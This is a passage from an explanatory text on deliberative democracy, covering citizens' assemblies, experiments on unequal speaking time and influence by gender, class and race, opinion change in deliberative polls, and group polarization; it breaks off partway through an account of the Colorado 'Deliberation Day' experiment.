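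Organizers can also send more invitations to places where few people usually reply. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to the lowest-income postcodes, according to The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. This helps balance traits that vary by neighbourhood, such as income, but does much less to recruit people who are shy or distrustful.

### Four assemblies and their results

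British Columbia's government asked its citizens' assembly in 2004 whether the province should change how it turns votes into seats, and promised a referendum on any proposal. The draw for members balanced sex, age and region but not ethnicity, and Lindell (2023) notes in *Internal dynamics at work* that Indigenous members were appointed only later. The 160 members studied electoral systems, held public hearings and deliberated from January to November. They then voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation. In the 2005 referendum 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% supported it.

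The Irish Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a judge as chair, and met on weekends between 2016 and 2018. Parliament gave it five topics, including abortion, climate change and the ageing population. After five weekends on abortion, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitutional ban as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy.

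Ireland's Citizens' Assembly sends its reports to parliament, where a committee normally examines them before the government announces which recommendations it accepts. On abortion, the committee supported repealing the Eighth Amendment, the government called a referendum, and 66.4% of voters approved the change in May 2018. Parliament then legalized abortion on request up to twelve weeks. The climate recommendations influenced a government plan in 2019, but those on fixed-term parliaments and referendums had much less effect.

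It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed to the referendum result, because Irish opinion on abortion had been shifting for years. The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that a vote was safe to hold. Later assemblies had less success. In 2024 voters rejected constitutional amendments that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality, and Spada and Peixoto quote a press report that faith in assemblies had eroded within the government.

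President Emmanuel Macron convened the French climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. The government set both the topic and the goal, asking 150 citizens to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The citizens produced 149 proposals over seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Most of these passed by large majorities, but the citizens voted down a 28-hour working week.

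Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to voters, parliament or regulators, but he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. A 2021 climate law included many of the others in weaker form. The news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged. The government, which also counted partly adopted proposals, claimed a much larger share. When the members met again in 2021 to assess the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their work.

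The Dutch government asked a national climate assembly how the country could eat, use products and travel in ways that are better for the climate. IO+'s *Citizens climate assembly a test of political will to cooperate* (2025) reports that 175 people met for seven weekends and made 23 proposals, 13 of them with more than 75% support. One proposal was to halve food waste. In December 2025 the members presented the proposals to a caretaker cabinet and a newly elected parliament, neither of which had commissioned them.

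### Does choosing the question protect the powerful?

Elected politicians set the question for all four assemblies. Critics argue that such forums therefore preserve existing power. Organizers can withhold questions that threaten them, choose the experts, and afterwards claim public backing for the result. On this view, discussing how people eat and travel may distract from who profits from high emissions. Critics add that requiring people to argue from the common good burdens the disadvantaged, who must then show that everyone would gain from a change.

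Two political scientists who systematically reviewed this charge concluded that conservative effects are possible but avoidable. They did not regard access as the most serious problem, partly because Neblo and colleagues had found disadvantaged people so willing to take part. The acceptance rates above are less reassuring. The reviewers found individual cases, but no systematic test, of the charge that forums keep conflicts off the agenda. In one case, residents of French working-class districts discussed public housing with officials behind closed doors and turned private grievances into political demands, though only some of the residents remained politically active. The reviewers recommend tying forums firmly to decisions, so that officials cannot collect opinions without acting on them.

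In the assemblies described here, choosing the question gave politicians less control over the answer than the critics fear. The Irish members recommended a change that politicians had long avoided, and the French members asked for more than their president would accept. Governments kept more control at the end of the process, when they set referendum thresholds and decided which proposals to weaken. An assembly's own voting rule can also favour the status quo. Many guides recommend a threshold of around 80%, which makes any change harder to recommend, whoever the members are. Spada and Peixoto observe that supporters increasingly defend this threshold as a remedy for unrepresentative membership.

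These cases are prominent, however, and the charge is mainly about questions that governments never put to an assembly, so there are no votes on them to count. Austria's Good Council took up one such question, the distribution of wealth. Three of the five parties in parliament opposed wealth taxes, so Engelhorn convened the council herself. Its members could give away her money but had no formal way to change the law.

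## Who speaks, and who is listened to?

Even in an assembly whose members match the population, some people talk far more than others. In 1997 the American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that the talkers are usually people who already have social advantages. Deliberation rewards calm, orderly argument from general principles, and highly educated people in professional jobs get plenty of practice at it. A forum where everyone is expected to argue this way therefore favours them, even though it looks neutral.

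Sanders also warned that listeners may discount what women or members of minorities say because of who they are. A better argument does not help then, because "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". She argued that a society needs a commitment to equality before it can deliberate well, and that deliberation alone will not create that commitment. Making an unequal society's institutions more deliberative could therefore make them less democratic, even if they looked more like the ideal.

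*Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2016) replies that critics rely too much on juries and psychology experiments, which lack the moderators, balanced briefings and experts of a mini-public. In its own data from Europolis, the 2009 poll on migration, some participants met every standard of good deliberation at least once, but working-class participants scored lower. The gap came mainly from appeals to the common good, where coders gave more credit for mentioning Europe or the world than for mentioning one's own country. A participant could reason well and still lose points on this measure, so some of the class gap may reflect the kind of bias in the standard that Sanders had in mind.

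### Time, attention and influence

At a forum on nuclear waste, a lorry driver might talk for ten minutes about a local road without anyone responding, while a retired engineer changes several minds with one sentence. The driver has more speaking time, but the engineer has more attention (others take up what she says) and more influence (the group's views or decisions change because of her). Researchers have measured all three, and the results differ.

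Gerber (2014), in *Equal Partners in Dialogue*, asks whether any group dominates the discussion and whether listeners consider everyone's claims on equal terms. The ideal does not require everyone to speak the same amount, and a participant may stay quiet because somebody else has already made her point. Unequal speaking time is more troubling if the quiet people mostly belong to the same social group and the others treat them as less important.

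### An experiment on gender and voting rules

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested how women's share of the talk depends on the number of women in a group and on whether the group decides by majority or unanimously. They recruited 470 students and local residents in two American towns and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group's number of women, from zero to five, and its decision rule.

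The researchers told the participants that they would later do a task for money, but not what the task was. First each group had to choose the "most just" way to share out its members' earnings. It could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum income, or divide the total equally. The choice would apply to the group's own pay, and the participants were to think of it as a rule for society too. They talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person separately so that they could count how many seconds each one spoke. Afterwards everyone privately named the most influential member of the group, and then they did the paid task, which was correcting spelling mistakes.

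An equal share of the talk in a group of five is 20%. The table gives the average share for each man and each woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

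Men spoke significantly more than women in five of the eight kinds of group, and women never spoke significantly more than men. Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as each of the men, but in groups of four women and one man, the women spoke slightly more on average than the man. Under unanimity, the gap was small in groups with few women and largest in groups with four.

Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to the expectations each rule creates. When a decision must be unanimous, any member can block it, so the others have a reason to hear everyone out. Majority rule makes the discussion more of a contest, and members of a small minority may conclude that their views do not matter. Unanimity should therefore encourage whoever is outnumbered. Outnumbered women start well below an equal share, so the encouragement brings them close to it, whereas outnumbered men start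 at about an equal share and rise well above it.

Part of the pattern under unanimity is arithmetic, however. Each woman's share stayed between 17.3% and 17.9% however many women there were. If one woman falls two points short of an equal share, four men split those two points, but if four women each fall two points short, one man gets all eight. So the women in the last row spoke about as much as a lone woman did, although the gap between them and the man was four times as large. The comparison between the two rules is more informative. A lone woman took 17.9% of the talk under unanimity but only 13.0% under majority rule.

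One result did not fit the theory. Under majority rule, women in groups of three women and two men still spoke much less than the men. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result is noise. Noise is quite possible, because each figure in the table comes from only six to ten groups.

Women spoke less whether or not the majority shared their preferences, so agreement with where the discussion was going did not explain the gap. Differences in attitudes to equality did not explain it either.

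Members who talked more received more votes for most influential member. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 25% of the groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 53% and 73%. No lone woman came first under majority rule. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that the difference in speaking time accounts for 59% of the effect of decision rule and gender composition on the influence gap between men and women. That estimate is less secure than the experiment's other results because they did not randomly assign speaking time. The votes also measure perceived influence, and a person can seem influential without changing anyone's mind.

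### Interruptions

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant also searched the recordings for interruptions, as evidence about attention. They defined an interruption as two people talking at once for at least half a second while one of them clearly held the floor. They called it positive if the interrupter supported the speaker or completed her thought, and negative if the interrupter objected or changed the subject.

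In one group with two women that decided by majority rule, a man told a woman to go ahead, saying he talked too much. Within 25 seconds he had interrupted her three times, and then another man took over. In a group with one woman that had to decide unanimously, the woman and a man finished each other's sentences, and she asked the moderator on the group's behalf whether they could create their own option.

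These two groups were fairly typical. Under majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative when the group had few women, compared with less than 20% when it had many. Under unanimity, the number of women made no difference. How men were interrupted did not depend on the decision rule or the group's gender composition.

The main change was that positive interruptions became more common. Negative interruptions did not become significantly rarer as a share of women's turns. Outnumbered women under majority rule received positive interruptions at only 40% of the rate of the men in their groups. Women who received mostly negative interruptions got fewer votes as most influential and rated their own influence lower. For men, the link with votes was weaker, and there was no clear link with their ratings of their own influence.

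The interruptions may not have caused the loss of influence, because a speaker with a weak case may attract both more objections and fewer votes. Coders also agreed only moderately about which interruptions were negative (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.53). Mendelberg and colleagues argue that inconsistent coding would tend to hide a pattern rather than create one, which is reasonable if the coders' mistakes were random.

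All the participants in the experiment were non-Hispanic white Americans, because the researchers would have needed many more groups to study race as well. They discussed one subject in unmoderated groups of five strangers. A group of five cannot have equal numbers of men and women, so the experiment did not test the balance that most citizens' assemblies aim for.

Evidence from public meetings suggests that having more women present does not by itself give women an equal say. The political scientist Frank Bryan found that women's share of the speakers, relative to their numbers, was smaller at meetings with a higher proportion of women. After thirty years of research, he was still "stumped" about what predicts women's involvement. In village assemblies in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) found that women had less say than men over the agenda. Other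 researchers who studied Indian village meetings, quoted by Mendelberg and colleagues, concluded that the meetings were "not a forum for women in their current form".

### Unequal voices in moderated forums

Deliberative polls have moderators and rules for discussion, so they are a better test of whether good design removes these inequalities. "Shaping Our Future", the 2021 poll of young Americans whose arguments DeliBERT counted, took place online over two days. Groups of about ten discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a climate jobs programme and economic inequality on the second. Software managed the discussion, and participants pressed a button to ask for a turn or to interrupt.

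| Comparison | Extra speaking time, first day | Extra speaking time, second day |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 34% | 54% |
| White participants, compared with participants of colour | 22% | 27% |
| Graduates and postgraduate students, compared with students taking a bachelor's degree | 30% | 54% |
| People with less education, compared with the same students | 5% | 26% |

The last row describes only people who took part in the conversation, so it may not contradict Sanders. On the first day, less educated participants had nearly four times the odds of saying nothing. Those who spoke on the second day had a lot to say about economic inequality and the jobs programme. The statistical model treats every second of talk as a separate event, which makes the published margins of error too narrow, so the 5% difference could easily be chance. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss as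 chance, and men also took about 30% more turns than women.

Despite these differences in averages, the groups overlapped a lot. Many women were talkative and many men were silent. Gender, race and education together explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time, so knowing all three would hardly help predict how long a participant spoke.

Speaking time also did not bring the influence that Sanders's objection would predict. Counting each group's discussion of each proposal as one case, the group's average opinion moved towards the initial view of its advantaged members in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on which members count as advantaged. A figure near half would be expected if these members had no special influence. Participants also did not consistently move towards the most vocal quarter of their group. They moved towards it on ranked-choice voting and away from it on one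 other proposal, and there was no clear overall effect on the remaining six.

This check measures only the direction of a shift, so a tiny movement counts as much as a large one. Most participants were also college students from a convenience sample. But researchers have found similar rates of opinion domination in other deliberative polls, including in a comparison of 21 polls discussed in a later section. Participants in a deliberative poll also receive a briefing, hear from experts and fill out a private questionnaire, so a talkative member of their small group is only one influence among several. In the gender experiment, the group had little to rely on except its own discussion.

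Europolis gives the best evidence on attention. Gerber studied 13 of its 25 groups, each of which discussed migration for about an hour and a half with a trained facilitator and simultaneous translation. For each speaker, she counted how many other members referred to that person's arguments at least once in a neutral or respectful way. The count ranged from zero to ten.

Working-class members received 39% less of this attention than others, although they did not speak for significantly less time. Women spoke for only about half as long as men, but the gap shrank considerably when Gerber left out the 11 people who never spoke. There was no clear sign that women got less attention overall, though they did get less in the groups with the greatest mix of nationalities. Speaking time is therefore a poor guide to who was ignored.

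How much attention people received depended heavily on how often they spoke (the correlation was 0.73). Sanders had noticed something similar in studies of juries, where an argument's success depended on having a "talkative promoter". Working-class members of Europolis made fewer speeches, which gave others less to respond to, so they may have received less attention without anyone deliberately ignoring them. But if attention goes mainly to those who speak often, a good point that someone makes once may go unnoticed.

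Gerber also looked at who responded to whom. Men, middle-class members and citizens of the older EU countries tended to take up arguments from people like themselves. Women, working-class members and citizens of the newer EU countries also mostly took up arguments from these dominant groups, perhaps because they regarded those groups as better advocates or had heard their arguments most often. This helped to keep the dominant groups at the centre of the discussion.

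### Which remedies have evidence?

Organizers usually rely on facilitators to keep a discussion fair, but there is little evidence that this works. The facilitators at Europolis had training and instructions to keep the discussion balanced, and large inequalities remained. The inequalities might have been worse without facilitators, but Gerber had no group without one for comparison. Facilitators at Europolis also differed in how much they intervened. According to Karpowitz and colleagues, moderators often focus more on getting every view aired than on how much time each person gets. A badly chosen facilitator can even add to the inequality. In public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, well-educated discussion leaders strongly influenced less educated participants.

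Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2019), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, studied a forum that combined trained moderators with software. Its 1,609 participants typed their comments in 275 sessions of 5 to 12 people. They usually appeared under their first names, without pictures of themselves, and nobody could interrupt because comments appeared only once they were finished. Women posted 8% fewer comments than men but wrote longer ones, so there was no significant gender gap in the number of words.

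Non-white participants still wrote about 17% fewer words than white participants and were less satisfied with the outcome. People over 65 wrote about 24% fewer words than those under 30. Older people may have found typing harder, but that would not obviously explain the difference by race.

The gender result is encouraging for text-based discussion, though typing may not be the reason for it. About 65% of participants were women, and a proposal passed if 75% of the group supported it, a rule Kennedy and colleagues consider closer in spirit to majority rule than to unanimity. The gender experiment found equality in spoken discussion under roughly these conditions. But the proportion of women made no significant difference in the text-based sessions, which suggests that something about the format did help.

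Men and women wrote more equal amounts in sessions with a recognizably female moderator, because men wrote less than in other sessions and women wrote about as much. This is an improvement if the men left out only repetition, but if they held back relevant objections, the discussion moved away from the ideal in another respect. The researchers did not assign moderators at random, so the sessions may also have differed in other ways.

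Software that manages turns in spoken discussion has a mixed record. Gerber cites online polls from 2004 and 2005 in which participation showed no bias by gender, education or age. "Shaping Our Future" used a newer platform with automated moderation but had all the gaps in the table above. A speaking queue prevents people from talking over one another, but it doesn't help those who never request a turn.

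Matching the voting rule to the make-up of the group is the only one of these remedies supported by a randomized experiment. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity where women are few and majority rule where women far outnumber men. If the nuclear waste forum had 50 men and 50 women, the organizers could form ten groups of four women and one man that decide by majority, and ten groups of one woman and four men that decide unanimously. In the experiment, neither kind of group had a significant gender gap.

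Few organizers would want to run a forum this way. The arrangement addresses only one kind of inequality, and groups balanced by gender might be badly unbalanced by class or race. It cannot work in a deliberative poll, where groups make no decision. Requiring unanimity also pressures people to agree, so a woman who gets more time to speak may be less free to dissent at the end.

Another option is to have men and women deliberate separately. In the experiment, women in all-female groups spoke for longer than women in mixed groups with a female majority. Their discussions also had more positive interruptions, many of them substantive. Women in these groups who were interrupted negatively did not rate their own influence any lower.

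Budapest held two women-only citizens' assemblies in 2025. *Legitimacy, Voice, and Gender in the Context of Women-Only Citizens' Assemblies* (Bordos and Perpek, 2026) describes them as the first in the world. Bordos and Perpek are examining the assemblies' recommendations, interviews with facilitators and a focus group of members to find out whether the setting allowed women to raise different concerns. They also ask whether such assemblies risk reinforcing separation. No measurements of speaking time or influence from Budapest are available yet. A women-only assembly could still have the inequalities of class and education found at Europolis. Women can speak there without men interrupting, but men affected by the same decision cannot answer their arguments or be persuaded by them.

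## Do participants change their minds for good reasons?

In an ideal discourse, people change their minds only because of the merits of the arguments. Rosenberg (2005), in *The Empirical Study of Democracy*, doubts that most people can do what this requires, which is to organize their preferences around higher goals and to understand another person's view well enough to offer reasons that would persuade that person. In Rosenberg's research, which relied largely on interviews and experiments, only a small minority could do either. When someone challenged their view of a policy, most people repeated it or defended it with another specific preference. If they behave the same way in forums, an equal right to speak will not make them equal participants, and much of the change in their opinions will have little to do with reasons.

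Rosenberg also argues that researchers should test these abilities in group discussion, because people may reason differently there than alone. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (*How Deliberation Happens*, 2023) expect people to reason better in groups. A person thinking alone tends to look for reasons that support what she already believes, but in a group she has to convince people who can point out what she has missed.

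### Do the people who learn most change most?

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when 301 people spent a weekend discussing crime. They came from a random sample of 869 and were fairly representative of it, though they knew slightly more about law and politics than those who stayed at home. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) compared their answers before and after the weekend.

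Participants learned a good deal about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Their knowledge of general politics, such as the number of MPs, did not improve over the weekend.

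Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights, including the right to silence. Average support for the death penalty stayed the same because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but 42% of participants changed their answer.

To find out whether learning drove these changes, Luskin and colleagues used participants' final scores on seven factual questions as a stand-in for learning. They didn't use the improvement in score because someone who answered all seven correctly at the start had no room to improve. On four of five topics, participants who ended with a perfect score had moved further in the direction the whole sample moved than those who ended with no correct answers, by about 7% to 10% of the scale. The exception was the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools.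 Participants came to see these as more important, but the best informed did not move more than others.

This is limited evidence for learning because it relies on what participants knew at the end. A solicitor who knew every answer before arriving counts as having learned as much as a lorry driver who learned them all that weekend. Luskin and colleagues reply that knowledgeable people usually pick up more new information, including facts that a seven-question test cannot cover. That is plausible, but it is an assumption. The two facts that participants learned best also support an argument for sending fewer people to prison, so a one-sided briefing could produce a similar result.

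The Manchester poll had no control group, so events outside the hotel could in principle have changed people's views. An American deliberative poll in 1996 had two control groups, and most of the significant changes held up when compared with those groups. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) reports that gains of about ten percentage points on factual questions are very common in such polls. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites a count by Fishkin in which 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes from nine national polls changed significantly.

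Two referendums fit the idea that information changes participants' minds. Before Australia voted in 1999 on becoming a republic, the share of participants who understood how the prime minister could dismiss the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%, and support for the republic rose by 16%. Before Denmark voted on the euro in 2000, participants' voting intentions hardly changed. Denmark had already held six referendums on European questions, so participants there probably had less to learn.

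The Danish poll also shows what a forum can add to reading at home. Researchers questioned participants again when they arrived for the weekend, and found that in the preceding weeks supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts in its favour, while opponents had mostly learned facts against it. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had been avoiding. This is closer to the ideal than a simple gain in knowledge, though the evidence comes from a single poll.

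### America in One Room

In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend of discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions without being briefed or joining the discussions. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, most Republicans and most Democrats started on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme rating possible.

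| Proposal | Republicans' average, before and after | Democrats' average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 7.5 → 5.7 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
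| Give every newborn child a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

Compared with the control group, which hardly moved, the parties drew significantly closer or ended up on the same side on 20 of the 26 proposals. The most extreme participants moderated more than their counterparts in the control group on all 26. Extreme opinions would look more moderate the second time even if nothing had happened, because people who begin at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, but the control group faced the same limit.

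The control group makes it very likely that the weekend caused the shifts, but it doesn't show how. Some participants had relevant reasons. Democrats worried about how much the more ambitious proposals would add to the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places with different living costs. Participants also came to like the other party more, with Democrats' warmth ratings of Republicans rising by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14. People may listen more fairly to those they like, or just find it easier to agree with them.

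In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarized questions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average position | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
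| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About a third of the overall shift remained, and even that seems to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not matter for public consultation, which is supposed to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, participants go back to their usual friends and news sources, and forget. But we would see the same figures if people had got carried away during the weekend and later recovered their own judgment.

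Participants' interest in politics lasted longer than the changes in their policy views. Ten months later, they followed the election campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. A loss of interest therefore cannot explain why their policy views reverted.

A year after the weekend, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Part of this gap may have existed from the start. Participants were better educated than the control group and about a third of a point more liberal on the ten-point scale, a larger difference than the overall shift over the weekend. A statistical model that adjusted for such differences still predicted fewer Biden voters than there were among participants who had started slightly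 left of centre. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the excess to a "civic awakening" that led people to connect their votes with their policy views. That could be an improvement in how people choose, but it is different from lasting agreement with the conclusions they had reached in Dallas.

### Information or discussion?

Participants in these forums read, listen to experts and talk to each other, so comparing them with people who did none of these cannot show which activity changed their minds. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) found that attitudes in an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that much of the deliberation happened as jurors weighed the considerations in their own heads, which they call "deliberation within".

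If that holds generally, researchers should not attribute all the change between the first and last questionnaires to group discussion. Organizers would also need to take more care over what goes into the briefing, since an omission could settle most people's views before anyone had a chance to ask about it.

The finding comes from one small jury, and it does not show that discussion is unnecessary. Jurors received the information first, so opinions that were easy to change could have changed before the discussion began. Jurors also knew they would soon have to discuss the question, which may have made them listen more carefully. As Curato and colleagues point out, early changes can reflect the anticipation of a discussion as well as the information itself.

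By contrast, in deliberative polls that tested the components separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, according to Fishkin and colleagues' 2021 article. The results may be compatible, since getting a booklet in the post is very different from preparing for a debate. A better test would randomly assign people to read the material alone, to read it while expecting a discussion, or to read it and then discuss it. Fishkin and Luskin acknowledge not knowing how much the briefing, the moderators or the mix of people in a group each contribute.

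Habermas's test of a norm requires other people who can respond, so private study would not meet it even if it gave everyone excellent reasons.

### Do opinions fit together better afterwards?

Researchers can also look for signs of reasoning in the pattern of opinions. Fishkin and Luskin report that after deliberation, participants' policy views were easier to predict from their values and factual beliefs. Two other measures compare opinions across the whole group.

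One of these is single-peakedness, which means that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three people at the nuclear waste forum rank three options: open the site now, wait for the railway, or never open it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Now | Wait | Never |
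| Ben | Wait | Never | Now |
| Carla | Never | Now | Wait |

One majority prefers "now" to "wait", another prefers "wait" to "never", and a third prefers "never" to "now". Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members would prefer another. When the options are ordered "now", "wait", "never", Anna and Ben have single-peaked preferences, but Carla does not, because she ranks the middle option last. If discussion leads her to rank "wait" second and "now" third, all three members have single-peaked preferences, and "wait" beats each alternative by two votes to one.

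The philosopher Christian List and colleagues measure single-peakedness as the largest share of a group whose preferences fit one common line. In this example, it rises from two-thirds to 100%, although the three still have different favourites. Fishkin and Luskin report that in real deliberative polls, the share tended to rise on issues that had not received much public attention. The increase came mainly from the participants who ended up best informed, which suggests they had learned what the dispute was about.

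The other measure is the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares agreement on considerations with agreement on policies. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements from most to least agreement, such as "the road is damaging the coral reefs", and then ranks a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their answers on the statements correlate (c) and how strongly their policy rankings correlate (p). The pair's inconsistency is

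|c − p| / √2

which is the distance from the line c = p on a graph. Averaging over all pairs gives the group's index, which is higher when the distances are smaller and near zero when the pattern looks random.

If Anna and Ben have a correlation of 0.8 on the considerations but only 0.2 on the policies, their inconsistency is 0.42. If discussion raises the policy correlation to 0.7, their inconsistency falls to 0.07. Two people with correlations of −0.4 on both have an inconsistency of zero. They disagree over the policies roughly as much as one would expect from their disagreement over the considerations, so agreement alone does not improve the score.

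Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, and it rose in 16. The most dramatic rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was in a 12-member jury in Queensland that considered the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before deliberation, the jurors agreed on many considerations but not on policies. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. In a Swedish study, the index rose substantially in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only answered the questionnaires.

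The index rose most in forums where participants first worked out their own rules for the discussion. This partly answers Rosenberg, because it suggests that ordinary people can connect considerations with policies with the right preparation. Social pressure is an unlikely explanation for the rise, since people who just went along with the group's policy would not usually adopt the same considerations in private. But information alone can also raise the index, and Niemeyer and colleagues find it hard to separate its effect from that of discussion.

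Neither measure shows that a group has moved towards A\*, the views its members would hold with unlimited information and reflection. If every participant reversed her ranking of the policies, any two people would agree exactly as much as before, so the Deliberative Reason Index would be the same, even if those most afraid of a leak now wanted to open the site at once. Single-peakedness would also stay the same if everybody swapped "now" and "never". Both measures depend on how people's opinions relate to one another, so a group that shares a false belief can score highly on both. Carla may even have been right the first time, if waiting would leave the waste in unsafe temporary storage for years.

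Niemeyer and colleagues leave the substance of the outcome out of their index because they want to measure reasoning without deciding what the right answer is. Luskin and colleagues, by contrast, think the change in average opinion may indicate the direction in which a fully informed public would differ from the actual one, but they concede that more information could reverse the change. For example, participants who read about the strength of the waste containers on Saturday might come to favour the site, then study the groundwater for another month and oppose it more firmly than when they arrived.

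## Does discussion push groups to extremes or towards the views of the advantaged?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make people more extreme, whether or not they have good reasons to be. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, imagines neighbours who tentatively favour gun control and meet after a school shooting. They will probably leave the meeting favouring it enthusiastically. Group polarization occurs when a group's average view moves, after discussion, further towards the extreme it already leaned to. The group's members can come to agree with each other more as this happens, whereas newspapers use "polarization" to mean two camps moving apart.

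A group can become more extreme without making a mistake. If its average support for the nuclear waste site rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its members might have reached 0.9 on full consideration. But suppose a second group, whose members have similar values, happens to start at 0.4 and falls to 0.2. Discussion has moved the two groups further apart, so at least one has moved away from what its members would think on full consideration.

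### Why would groups polarize?

One of the two mechanisms Sunstein describes is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose five people lean towards opening the site. Each knows two arguments for it that nobody else knows, and they all know the same argument against it. After the discussion, each person knows ten arguments for and one against. They have become more confident by listening to reasons, without any bullying or flattery. Their discussion still falls short of the ideal, because the group lacked the information it needed.

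The other mechanism is social comparison. People want to compare well with those around them. Someone who thinks of herself as a firm supporter of the site may find that the rest of the group is just as firm, and take a stronger position to avoid looking lukewarm. This can happen even if she learns only what the others think and hears none of their arguments.

Both mechanisms predict polarization when most of a group leans the same way, so psychologists needed a case where the predictions differ. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates were put into groups with similar-sized camps on opposite sides of an issue. If social comparison drives the change, each camp should compete to be more committed and the gap between them should grow. If arguments drive it, each camp should hear reasons it had not considered and the gap should shrink. The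 gap shrank greatly, and the group average polarized only a little by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard most of the arguments.

This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it does not rule out a role for social comparison. The psychologists Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that arguments alone are enough to explain the shift.

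A third possibility is that people talk themselves into more extreme views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, and the effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Repetition does not make a case any better, so it would not make attitudes more extreme in ideal discourse.

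### Like-minded groups in Colorado

The best-known experiment on political discussion among like-minded people took place in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 citizens and formed five groups in each city. They screened participants with questions such as whether they would vote for a Democrat or a Republican if they had never heard of either candidate.

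Participants first gave their opinions privately on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then worked through numbered envelopes, with instructions to discuss one issue at a time and reach a consensus if possible. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions in private.

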